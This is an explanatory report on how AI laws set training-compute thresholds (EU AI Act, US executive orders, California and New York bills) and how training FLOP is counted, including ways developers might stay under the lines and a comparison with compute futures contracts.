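Buyers of compute get weaker compensation for failed delivery than buyers of electricity. Under a firm power contract, the seller pays the full extra cost of replacement. Amazon's credits for outages are 10% to 25% of the monthly fee, according to the *Defaultable-Commodity Framework* paper. A customer who reserved chips at $2.00 and had to replace them at $3.00 would recover at most 50 cents of the extra dollar. A delivery contract would need both stronger damages and rules on networks and locations to stop sellers from delivering the worst cluster that qualified.

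The seller would also need to know who would use the chips. Under the US rule that took effect in November, supplying too much computing power to Chinese companies can affect whether a data center may receive advanced chips. Grain receipts could be resold dozens of times because it did not matter to the warehouse who collected the wheat. A cloud company could not accept a reservation on the same terms. The CFTC has asked what extra identity checks compute markets would need.

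## How do laws define their compute thresholds?

CME's contracts are still pending with the CFTC, but developers of large AI models are already subject to laws with compute thresholds. The threshold is 10^25 FLOP in the EU AI Act and 10^26 FLOP in California's law. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, also set a threshold for the speed of computing clusters. A California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 would have measured training partly in dollars.

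### The EU's presumption

The AI Act has rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, and stricter rules for those with "systemic risk". Roughly, these are models so capable that they could harm public health, security or fundamental rights on a large scale. According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, which reproduces the law as of July 27, 2026, the stricter rules apply to a model if it has "high impact capabilities". The Act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

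High-impact capabilities are hard to test for, so under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a model "shall be presumed to have high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP in total. Exceeding that threshold is therefore only evidence of the capabilities, which are the law's actual criterion.

Developers of models in the class must test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the machines that hold it. These duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. It can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Models that were on the market before August 2, 2025, have until August 2, 2027, to comply.

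A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will, and it usually learns this before it crosses. A company that plans to run 20,000 H100s for 60 days at 50% utilization can expect to use about 5.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so it may have to notify the Commission before training starts. Under the Commission's guidelines, the developer should report its compute to two significant digits and describe how it estimated the figure. A developer that expects to stay below the threshold should still track its compute use throughout the model's life, since later training counts towards the same total.

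### Contesting the presumption

Article 52 lets a developer argue, in its notification, that a model above the threshold "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk. The developer must supply the evidence, such as benchmark results or forecasts of them. The Commission then decides whether the model is among the most advanced at that time, and it gives weight to how far the training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The argument is therefore more likely to succeed for a model at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP than for one at 10^26.

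Under the guidelines, a developer cannot argue that a model is safe because of its safeguards. The Commission reasons that a model that needs safeguards still poses the risk. The stricter duties apply while the Commission considers the developer's arguments. If it accepts them, the duties end, but the developer must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

The models in this class can change over time because the law compares them with the most advanced models. A 2024 model that was once among the best could now be well behind them and still be above the 10^25 FLOP threshold. Its developer could argue that the model should leave the class because it has fallen behind, but the presumption would apply until the Commission agreed.

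The Commission can also designate a model that never crossed the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It must consider the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, which include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the training compute, and the number of users, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models*. A developer may ask for a reassessment six months after such a designation, but only with new reasons, according to the European Commission's *Article 52*. The Commission must publish a list of the models in the class.

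### Who can change 10^25

EU lawmakers agreed on the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations in late 2023. Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, for example when algorithms or hardware improve. The Commission does this through a delegated act, a rule it writes itself that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. This is much faster than amending the Act through ordinary legislation.

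The Commission had not used this power when the consolidated text appeared in July 2026. That text includes the changes from the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, which altered other parts of the Act but left the 10^25 threshold in place. In February, the law firm Simmons & Simmons reported in *AI View* (2026) that the Commission had tentatively scheduled a delegated act for 2026 on the threshold and had given low priority to more detailed criteria on matters other than compute.

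By April, experts and national governments were urging an update to the 10^25 threshold, but the Commission had not committed to one, according to Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*. Bertuzzi expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months. Raising it would exempt the developers of models that are no longer exceptional, but better algorithms are a reason to lower it. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, propose that regulators and experts review the threshold regularly, so that changes would not depend on someone deciding that it was badly outdated.

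### A lower line for general-purpose models

The AI Act requires general-purpose models to display "significant generality" but sets no compute threshold for the category as a whole. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text, speech, images from text, or video from text.

The EU threshold of 10^23 floating-point operations is typical for a model with a billion parameters trained on a lot of data. On H100s at 50% utilization, it takes about 56,000 GPU-hours, which cost roughly $135,000 at $2.40 an hour. The draft guidelines suggested 10^22, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The Commission raised the figure after deciding that some of the small models it had used as examples were unrepresentative, since academic groups and non-profits had trained them purely for research.

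The guidelines allow exceptions in both directions. A model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose even if training it took 10^24 FLOP, and neither is one that only plays chess or forecasts the weather. A smaller model that can do many tasks well may count as general-purpose. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) points out that "significant generality" remains undefined, so a developer with a borderline model has to rely on the examples.

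Developers of general-purpose models must document them, give information to companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source models are exempt from some of these duties unless they pose systemic risk. The guidelines don't bind developers or courts, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

They also cover companies that modify someone else's model. A company that fine-tunes a model, or trains it further on a smaller dataset, normally takes on no duties as a provider, the Act's term for the company responsible for a model. It becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the original took 3 × 10^24 FLOP, the limit is 10^24 FLOP. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the limit is a third of the relevant legal threshold, or about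 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for other general-purpose models.

This produces odd results for the largest models. If the original took 6 × 10^25 FLOP to train, another company could use 1.5 × 10^25 to modify it without becoming a provider, although a new model trained with that much compute would exceed the systemic-risk threshold. A company that did not know the original's compute would become a provider at 3.3 × 10^24, a sixth of the limit for a company that knew it. Most fine-tuning uses far less compute than this, so the rule will rarely matter unless companies begin to retrain other people's models on a large scale.

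### Executive Order 14110

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, was the first US rule to use a threshold for training compute. It applied to any model trained with more than "10^26 integer or floating-point operations". The EU's wording leaves out integer operations, which work on whole numbers. A developer planning such a model had to tell the government about its training, its measures to prevent theft, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model behave dangerously. The order did not require developers to get permission to train or release a model.

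The threshold was a thousand times lower, 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA and protein sequences. These models are much smaller than language models, but the government worried that they might help someone design a pathogen. ESM3, a protein model that EvolutionaryScale released in 2024, took about 10^24 operations to train, which put it above this threshold but below the general one.

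Companies also had to report the location and total computing power of any large cluster. A cluster counted if its machines were in one data center and connected by a network of over 100 gigabits per second, and if the cluster had a theoretical maximum speed of 10^20 operations per second for training AI. Heim and Koessler note that this type of threshold is different because it depends on owning the machines, not on how they are used. A company that only ran finished models on its cluster would still have had to report it.

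The order did not specify the numerical precision. Reaching its threshold of 10^20 FLOP/s takes about 101,000 H100s at 16 bits, and half as many at 8 bits. The phrase "for training AI" suggested the formats that developers actually train in, but those change. The threshold also applied only to a single data center, so two sites with 60,000 H100s each would have been below it at 16 bits even if a fast link joined them. The export rule of November 2026 adds linked data centers together, but only for its own purposes.

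All these figures were provisional because the order told the Secretary of Commerce to define the technical conditions and update them regularly. In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports. It kept the 10^26 and 10^20 thresholds but raised the network speed threshold to 300 gigabits per second and excluded gains from sparsity. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, before the bureau finalized the rule.

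### A test score in place of a count

Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026, applies to "covered frontier models" but uses no compute figure to define them. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), tells several agencies to develop a classified process for testing how good models are at cyberattack and defense. The director of the National Security Agency then decides how capable a model must be to be covered.

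Developers may ask the government whether a model qualifies, and may give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The framework is voluntary, and the order rules out using it to create a licensing requirement.

A test score measures dangerous abilities more directly than a count of operations does, and it would catch a small model with unusual hacking skills. But a developer can check for itself whether its model crosses a public compute threshold, while under this order it has to ask the government because the benchmark is classified.

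### SB 1047 and the price of compute

California's SB 1047 would have covered a model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and that compute cost more than $100 million at the "average market prices of cloud compute" when training began. The developer would have made a reasonable assessment of the cost. Someone who fine-tuned a covered model would have been responsible for the result if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

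The developer would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, hire outside auditors, and take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or comparable damage. When critics claimed that the bill would burden startups, supporters could point to the cost test, since few startups spend $100 million on one model.

The cost test depended on the rental price of chips. On H100s at 50% utilization, 10^26 operations take about 56 million GPU-hours. The bill would have applied at $1.80 an hour, when they cost $101 million, but not at $1.70, when they cost $95 million. Heim and Koessler estimate that the same number of operations would cost $70 million at the $1.80 price, assuming the chips run closer to their peak. On that estimate, a developer could have used about 1.4 × 10^26 operations before the bill applied.

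Because a model had to pass both tests, the real threshold was

threshold in operations = the larger of 10^26 and ($100 million ÷ market price per operation)

Falling prices would have raised the threshold, but rising prices could never have pushed it below 10^26. If the rent for an H100 had dropped to $0.90 an hour, the threshold at 50% utilization would have been about 2 × 10^26. The bill did not say whose prices to average. The largest cloud companies charge $7 or more an hour on demand, and at that rate 56 million GPU-hours would cost at least $390 million, so the choice of providers could have decided whether the law applied. Regulators could have settled which prices to use by adopting an index like those behind the proposed futures contracts.

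From 2027, a state agency could have changed the compute threshold, and the $100 million cost threshold would have risen with inflation. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024, objecting that it covered only the largest and most expensive models and that smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous. That objection applies to every compute threshold, but it was stronger against this bill because the bill imposed heavy duties.

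### California and New York

Newsom signed a lighter law, SB 53, a year later, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, counting those used for later fine-tuning and other major changes by the developer. It replaces the cost test with a test of company size, defining a "large frontier developer" as one whose revenue, including its affiliates' revenue, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

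Every frontier developer must publish basic information about a new model upon release and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life. Large frontier developers must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and send the state summaries of their assessments. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

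A startup with revenue of $40 million that trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations has only the basic duties under California's SB 53. The law does not apply to a company with revenue of $5 billion whose largest model took 5 × 10^25 operations to train. Both companies would be subject to the EU's full rules for systemic risk if they offered those models in Europe, unless they persuaded the European Commission otherwise.

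Revenue is easier to check than compute because companies already keep audited accounts. But it is a poor measure of danger, since a well-funded laboratory with no product could build one of the world's most capable models while earning almost nothing. California accepted this limitation to protect small companies.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with thresholds similar to SB 1047's, 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute costs. It also covered models made by distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's outputs, if that training used more than $5 million of compute. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December on condition that lawmakers amend it to follow California's law more closely. The amended act keeps the 10^26 threshold but replaces the cost test with California's $500 million revenue test. It gives developers 72 hours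 to report a safety incident, sets up an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services, and takes effect on January 1, 2027.

Neither state lets an agency change the 10^26 threshold on its own. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027, but the legislature has to pass them. Congress could also override both states' laws. In June 2026, members of both parties released a draft bill that would temporarily block certain state AI laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026).

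The table groups the rules by what they measure. "Training" in the third column means whatever compute the rule includes in its total, though developers can still disagree about how to count it.

| Rule | Quantity measured | Activities covered | Who can change the figure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | Operations: more than 10^25 FLOP | Work to improve the model before release, including fine-tuning | Commission, by delegated act | In force |
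| EU guidelines, general-purpose models | Operations: more than 10^23 FLOP, for models that generate language, images or video | Same as above | Commission, by revising the guidelines | In use, not binding |
| EU guidelines, modified models | Operations: more than a third of the original model's | The modification only | Commission, by revising the guidelines | In use, not binding |
| Executive Order 14110, models | Operations: more than 10^26, or 10^23 for biological data | Training, with no further definition | Secretary of Commerce | Revoked January 2025 |
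| Executive Order 14110, clusters | Speed: 10^20 operations per second, with links over 100 gigabits per second | None; owning the cluster is enough | Secretary of Commerce | Revoked January 2025 |
| Executive Order 14409 | Performance on classified cyber tests | None | Director of the National Security Agency | Voluntary |
| California SB 1047 | Operations and money: more than 10^26 and more than $100 million | Training, with a separate test for fine-tuning | State agency from 2027; inflation for the dollar figure | Vetoed September 2024 |
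| California SB 53 | Operations: more than 10^26; revenue above $500 million for the fullest duties | Original training and the developer's later changes | Legislature, with yearly advice from a state department | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Operations: more than 10^26; revenue above $500 million | Closely follows California | Legislature | Takes effect January 2027 |

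## How is training compute counted, and how far can two counts differ?

The AI Act and the US state laws set thresholds in operations, but none contains a formula for counting operations. For the AI Act, an annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) describes two methods, one that starts from the chips and one that starts from the model. A developer may use any method, as long as it believes its estimate is accurate to within 30% and documents its assumptions. For a model near the threshold, the annex's two methods can give counts on opposite sides of it.

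### Counting from the chips

The hardware method uses the formula C = N × L × H × U (chips × seconds × peak speed × utilization). A developer with several kinds of chips uses their average peak speed. If it adds chips partway through the run, it calculates each period separately and sums the results.

The first three figures come from logs and datasheets, but utilization is harder to determine. The European Commission assumes 50% in its examples. Erben and colleagues, who studied the thresholds for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, put the usual range for language models at 20% to 60%, so the total can vary by a factor of three.

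A developer can measure utilization instead of guessing it, usually by comparing the tokens its chips process per second with the most they could process at peak speed. But calculating that maximum requires the number of operations per token, which comes from the other method. The hardware method then only repeats the other count and cannot serve as a check on it. Nvidia's standard monitoring tool also reports a figure called utilization, but that is the share of time the chip was doing any work. It can be close to 100% while the chip runs far below its peak speed, so using it in the formula would greatly overstate the total.

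### Counting from the model

The architecture method needs no information about chips. For each token in the training data, the model multiplies every parameter by a number and adds the result to a running sum, which makes two operations per parameter. This step is the forward pass. In the backward pass, the computer works out how to change each parameter to reduce the model's error, which takes about four more. The total is therefore

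training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token counts every time the model processes it. In one of the Commission's examples, a developer had only 61 billion tokens but trained on them 164 times, for a total of about 10 trillion. The number of tokens matters as much as the size of the model. In another example, a model with 600 million parameters took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP to train on 36 trillion tokens, while a model six times as large took only 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP to train on 3.3 trillion.

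The formula applies to dense transformers, language models in which every token uses every parameter. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token, and Erben and colleagues count only those. Suppose a model has 600 billion parameters, uses 40 billion of them per token, and trains on 15 trillion tokens. Counting only those 40 billion gives a total of 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP. Counting all the parameters would give 5.4 × 10^25, 15 times as much and well over the EU threshold.

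The formula also leaves out attention, the step in which a transformer compares each token with others in the same passage. For Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained mostly on passages of about 8,000 tokens, the simple formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and a detailed count gives 4.06 × 10^25. Longer passages widen the gap. The Commission allows the simple formula if a model has significantly more parameters than a twelfth of the number of tokens in its input. Every modern language model meets this condition, because a twelfth of even a million tokens is only about 83,000. The 2020 paper on scaling laws that the Commission cites for the formula applies the condition to the model's width, the number of values it stores for each token, which is much smaller than its number of parameters. By that standard, a model with a width of 8,000 would need the detailed count once its passages approached 100,000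 tokens.

### One model counted both ways

Meta released Llama 3 70B, a dense model with 70 billion parameters, in April 2024. It reported training the model on more than 15 trillion tokens, which took 6.4 million GPU-hours on H100s. The architecture method gives

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

That is below the EU threshold of 10^25. If the chips had run at their 16-bit peak the whole time, the hardware method would give

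6.4 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 989 trillion FLOP/s ≈ 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP

The two methods agree only if utilization was about 28%, which is plausible but near the low end of the usual range. The hardware count reaches the threshold at 44% utilization. At 50%, the figure the Commission assumes in its examples, the hardware count is 1.1 × 10^25, and the developer would have to notify the Commission.

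The guidelines allow a 30% margin, measured from the reported estimate, so both counts could be acceptable. An estimate of 6.3 × 10^24 allows for a true total of up to 8.2 × 10^24, and an estimate of 1.1 × 10^25 allows for one as low as 7.7 × 10^24. A true total of 8.1 × 10^24 would fall within both ranges. The margin therefore does not settle which count is right, but the lower one deserves more trust because Meta knew the number of parameters and tokens, whereas the higher one depends on an assumed 50%. The margin matters for any model close to the threshold, since a developer that estimates 8 × 10^24 need not notify the Commission even though the true total could be as high as 1.04 × 10^25.

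Erben and colleagues compared the two methods for 23 models whose developers had published enough information, and found that the counts differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. They proposed that developers report both counts and compare their geometric mean (the square root of their product) with the threshold. For Llama 3 70B at 50% utilization, the geometric mean would be 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP, below the threshold. An annex to their study specifies the harmonic mean instead, which gives 8.1 × 10^24. The Commission did not adopt this rule. A developer can choose either method and need not report the other count.

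### What precision does to the count

Under the Commission's guidelines, an operation counts the same at any precision. If Meta had trained Llama 3 70B at 8 bits instead of 16, the architecture count would still have been 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. But an H100 is twice as fast at 8 bits, so at the same utilization the job would have needed 3.2 million GPU-hours instead of 6.4 million. At $2.40 per GPU-hour, the cost would have fallen from about $15.4 million to $7.7 million.

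The argument for counting operations equally at every precision is that lower precision does little harm to the trained model. Erben and colleagues report that a model trained with 32-bit operations is only marginally better than one trained with the same number of 16-bit operations. The TPP measure in US export rules instead gives an 8-bit operation half the weight of a 16-bit one. If the AI Act weighted operations this way, a developer could halve its total by switching from 16 bits to 8 and still get a very similar model.

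Because operations count equally at every precision, the hardware method needs the chip's peak speed at the precision used in training. A developer that trained at 8 bits but used the H100's 16-bit speed would report half the true figure. When jobs at different precisions share a chip, their use of it is hard to separate. Erben and colleagues suggest using the peak speed for the lowest precision, which may overstate the total but will not cause a large model to be missed.

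At one-bit precision, it becomes unclear what counts as an operation. A design called BitNet replaces most multiplications with much simpler binary steps. Erben and colleagues calculate that if regulators converted those steps into ordinary operations by the energy they use, the 6 in the formula would drop to about 0.16, and a run of 10^25 would count as 2.7 × 10^23. They recommend counting the steps the computer actually performs. Binary steps also fall outside the EU threshold, which covers only floating-point operations. The US thresholds include integer operations, so they would be harder to avoid this way.

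### Which work counts

The AI Act refers to the "cumulative" compute used for training. Under its recitals, this includes work to improve a model's capabilities before deployment, such as pre-training (the large initial run), fine-tuning and generating synthetic data (training data written by a model). The Commission's general rule is that developers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, with a list of exceptions. For its lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP, however, it counts only compute that directly updates the parameters. A model that used 9 × 10^22 FLOP for updates and 5 × 10^22 FLOP to generate private synthetic data is therefore below that threshold, although the total exceeds it.

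Erben and colleagues wrote their own rules, and the table shows where these differ from the guidelines. The researchers would count anything that updates the final model's parameters, and any work useful only for training that model.

| Activity | Included under the EU guidelines? | Included in the 2025 study's proposal? |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Yes | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data | Yes, with rejected samples | No, if it could also train other models |
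| Generating public synthetic data | No | No |
| Training a "teacher" model for distillation | No | No |
| Training a model that scores answers | No | No, unless both models train together |
| Failed experiments and exploratory research | No | No |
| Merging separately trained models | Yes, the compute of all of them | Yes, but a shared starting model counts once |
| Building a mixture of experts from trained models | Yes, the compute of all of them | Only the largest model |

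Suppose a developer uses ten models, each trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP, as the starting point for a mixture of experts. The new model's count starts at 2 × 10^25 FLOP under the guidelines, which is twice the threshold, but at 2 × 10^24 under the study's proposal. The study argues that combining models mostly reuses abilities they already have, but acknowledges that a developer could hide compute this way.

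The treatment of synthetic data can change a total just as much. In the Commission's example, a model writes 100 samples and the developer keeps the best 10. Writing a token takes a forward pass, or two operations per parameter, and training on one takes six. If models of the same size do the writing and the learning, and all the samples are the same length, then for each parameter and each token of sample length the developer performs

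100 × 2 + 10 × 6 = 260 operations

The guidelines include all 260, while the study would include only the 60 used in training. The Commission exempts public synthetic data because developers may be unable to tell it apart from other public text. Read literally, that exemption would let a developer reduce its count from 260 to 60 by publishing the samples. A developer that buys private synthetic data should include the compute used to generate it, but may have no way of finding out how much that was.

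Reinforcement learning also mixes writing with training, since the model writes practice answers and then learns from their scores. The most extreme example in the study is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Choosing one move in a practice game took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, while learning from that move took 10^11 FLOP. Counting only the learning would have missed more than 99% of the compute. Erben and colleagues would include both parts, because the practice games were of little use for training any other program. The guidelines do not mention practice, but the general rule seems to cover it. Reinforcement learning was once a small part of training a language model, but the Chinese company DeepSeek then used about 20% of the compute for its reasoning model R1 on work after pre-training.

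Practice also makes the hardware method less reliable, because chips usually run further below their peak when a model is generating text than when it is training. Suppose a developer spends a million H100-hours on pre-training at 40% utilization and another million on practice at 10%. The true total is 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP. If the developer applied 40% to all the hours, it would report 2.8 × 10^24, which is outside the 30% margin.

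Chips also do work that developers don't have to count under the rules. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results in the forward pass and recalculate them in the backward pass, and the Commission lets them ignore the repeated work. Repeating the whole forward pass would raise the number of operations per parameter from six to eight. The chips would then perform 1.07 × 10^25 FLOP in a run that counts as 8 × 10^24 under the rules, and a developer using the hardware method would have to subtract the difference to stay under the threshold. Hardware failures matter much less. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that breakdowns about every three hours during Llama 3's training reduced utilization by only about 1%.

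None of these rules is a formal technical standard. The European Parliament research service's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that the Commission has not yet asked Europe's standards bodies for a harmonized standard for general-purpose models. Developers who followed such a standard would be legally presumed to comply.

### Getting more from fewer operations

A developer can also count correctly and still stay below a threshold by using methods that get more ability out of each operation. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines four such methods: fine-tuning, reusing trained models, expanding a trained model, and spending more compute on each answer. The paper predates the Commission's guidelines and was written while Executive Order 14110 was still in force.

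Under the executive order, it was unclear whether fine-tuning counted at all. A developer might have trained a model to just below the threshold and then continued training it under the name of fine-tuning. Pistillo and Villalobos proposed including fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original compute. They chose that figure because they wanted the smallest increase that reliably improves a model. In the scaling law they used, a model's error is proportional to compute^(−0.15), and measured error varies by about 1% by chance, so they looked for an improvement of 2%:

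increase in compute = 0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144, or 14.4%

The guidelines close this gap for a developer's own models, since all its fine-tuning counts. For companies that modify someone else's model, the limit is a third of the original compute. According to Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, the Commission treats passing that limit as a sign that the modification has significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. A company could therefore use 30% of the original compute, twice the level at which Pistillo and Villalobos expect new general abilities, without taking on a provider's duties. No rule based on compute will catch every improvement. Pistillo and Villalobos cite one method that greatly improved models on some tasks using only 0.1% to 1% of the original compute.

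Distillation is harder to deal with. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that it can produce similar abilities with as little as a tenth of the compute. The savings vary widely, and were 60% in one experiment. They warn that a developer could train a teacher model above the threshold, never release it, and sell only a smaller student model.

The Commission's guidelines leave partly open whether a teacher model's training compute counts toward a student distilled from it. Suppose a developer trains a 400-billion-parameter teacher with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and uses it to write a trillion tokens for a student. Writing the tokens takes 8 × 10^23 FLOP, and training the student takes another 3 × 10^24. Under one passage, the teacher's own training does not count, so the student's total is 3.8 × 10^24. In another, the Commission treats whatever a developer does with a model after its large pre-training run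 as part of the same model, and mentions distillation when explaining why. On that reading, the student would belong to the same regulated model as its teacher. The Commission does not explain how the two passages fit together. If the teacher belongs to another company, the second passage does not apply, and only the compute for the data and the student counts.

Pistillo and Villalobos suggest two remedies. Regulators could cover every student model whose teacher exceeded the threshold, or set a threshold ten times lower for distilled models, which would be 10^24 FLOP in the EU. Either way, regulators would need to know how a developer trained its model as well as how much compute it used.

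Expansion means adding new, untrained parameters to a trained model and continuing the training. In the experiments that Pistillo and Villalobos reviewed, this took 20% to 76% less compute than training the larger model from scratch. The guidelines require developers to include the compute behind any weights they reuse. If a developer trains a model with 6 × 10^24 FLOP and uses another 6 × 10^24 to expand it, the total of 1.2 × 10^25 is over the threshold. But if expansion halves the compute needed, a developer could match a 10^25 FLOP model trained from scratch with a total of 5 × 10^24 FLOP, and the presumption would not apply.

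The remaining method is to move compute from training to use. A model can write many answers to the same question and pick the best, or reason at greater length before it answers. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the normal compute per answer can make up for about 100 times less training compute, so a model trained with 10^24 FLOP might perform like one trained with 10^26. They propose adding the equivalent training compute to the model's total, although they accept that the ratio differs between tasks and would be hard to enforce. The guidelines do not count compute that customers use after release. A developer who relied on this method would pay extra for every answer, so avoiding a law this way would be expensive for a product with millions of users but much cheaper for a small group that needs only a few answers.

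## Do the problems of a tradable unit also undermine FLOP thresholds?

Traders cannot agree how many H20-hours equal one H100-hour, but most of the differences that make GPU-hours hard to trade do not change a count of operations, which is what FLOP thresholds use. Two counts of the same model's training compute can still fall on opposite sides of the EU threshold. FLOP thresholds, unlike contracts, also depend on whether more operations mean more danger.

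### The same model on different chips

If a developer trains a dense language model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, the European Commission's simple formula gives 6 × (100 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12), or 9 × 10^24 FLOP. The number of GPU-hours depends heavily on the chip, but the FLOP count does not.

| Chip | GPU-hours at 50% utilization | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| H20 | 33.8 million | 9 × 10^24 FLOP |
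| H100 | 5.1 million | 9 × 10^24 FLOP |
| B200 | 2.2 million | 9 × 10^24 FLOP |

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, criticizes thresholds in general but accepts that FLOP counts are the same on any hardware. The count also doesn't depend on where the chips are, whether the developer rents or owns them, or what the provider pays after an outage. If a congested network makes a run take 1.4 times as long, the renter pays 40% more for the same number of operations.

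Hardware differences matter again when a developer calculates its total FLOP from GPU-hours. In the case of the congested network, a developer that still assumed 50% utilization would report 1.4 times the true figure. The true figure would be 29% below the reported one, just within the Commission's 30% margin. Measuring utilization for each stage avoids this error. *Thomson* (2026), a paper on further training of existing models, gives such a breakdown for B200s. Utilization was 85% in one model's additional pre-training and 35% in its first stage of reinforcement learning, so the same chip performed 6.9 × 10^18 FLOP per hour in the pre-training and 2.8 × 10^18 in the reinforcement learning.

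Hardware can also change how many operations a developer needs. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (Gupta, Walker and colleagues, 2024) cites a method of training across separate machines that produces models as good as those from ordinary training but takes more operations. A developer without a good cluster could therefore cross a threshold with a model no better than one a rival trained while staying below it.

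### What goes into the total

Traders and regulators both have to decide what to include, but the regulator's choice can matter more, because two reasonable rules for combining trained models can give totals that differ tenfold.

Hooker points out that companies often pass a task through several models in turn, or let a model use tools and work with other models. If a company chains five models that each took 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, their total of 1.5 × 10^25 exceeds the EU threshold, but the AI Act applies that threshold to each model separately, so the chain falls outside it.

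In 2024, Heim and Koessler proposed simplifying the count by including only pre-training. They argued that scaling laws describe pre-training, that fine-tuning usually adds about 1% to the total, and that other companies fine-tune the same model too often for anyone to keep recounting. Reinforcement learning has weakened the second argument, as DeepSeek's 20% figure for R1 shows. A developer that spends 8 × 10^24 FLOP on pre-training and the same again on reinforcement learning is above the EU's threshold, but would be below it if only pre-training counted.

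They also argue that the exact counting method is not critical because training compute grows so fast. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that it grows fivefold a year for frontier language models. At that rate, a disagreement by a factor of 1.4, the average gap between the Commission's two methods, equals about two and a half months of growth. A tenfold disagreement over what to include equals 17 months, so the argument is much stronger for measurement errors than for ambiguous rules.

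### Errors near a line

A 30% margin of error would be too large for a futures contract. At $2.35 per GPU-hour, a 30% error in the index would shift about $2.6 million between the two sides of a 5,000-contract position, and even a 1% error would shift $86,000. With a regulatory threshold, an error matters only if it puts a model on the wrong side. The EU and California thresholds are a factor of ten apart, so a model that took 3 × 10^25 FLOP would fall between them even if the count were off by 50%.

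Errors in counting FLOP matter most for models near a threshold. Epoch AI lists 33 models that it thinks took at least 10^25 FLOP to train, the newest from mid-2025, and gives a figure for 25 of them. Six of the 25 are between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10^25, so a count 1.4 times lower would put them under the EU threshold. None is within a factor of 1.4 of 10^26. Epoch AI names another 22 models that are probably below 10^25 FLOP but might not be. Developers know their own models' compute more precisely, but an outside regulator would face similar uncertainty.

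| Source of difficulty | Effect on a traded GPU-hour | Effect on a FLOP threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Chip model | Changes the value, at a rate that depends on the job | None on the count, but estimates from GPU-hours need the right speed |
| Precision | Fewer bits make an hour more productive | Same count at 8 or 16 bits, though one-bit designs strain the definition |
| Slow chips and networks | Customers get less work for their money | None, unless the developer guesses utilization |
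| Location, rental terms and outages | Change the price | None |
| New chip generations | The reference chip goes out of date | None, because an operation does not age |
| What to include | Moves the index | Can change the total tenfold |
| A 30% error | Moves money on every contract | Changes the answer only near a line |
| Whether the work is dangerous | Irrelevant | The reason for having a threshold |

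### Who gains from a wrong number

A trader gains $36,500 for each cent of error on 5,000 contracts. A developer gains nothing by reporting 4 × 10^25 FLOP instead of 5 × 10^25, because both are above the 10^25 threshold, but avoids all the extra duties by lowering its figure from 1.1 × 10^25 to 9.9 × 10^24.

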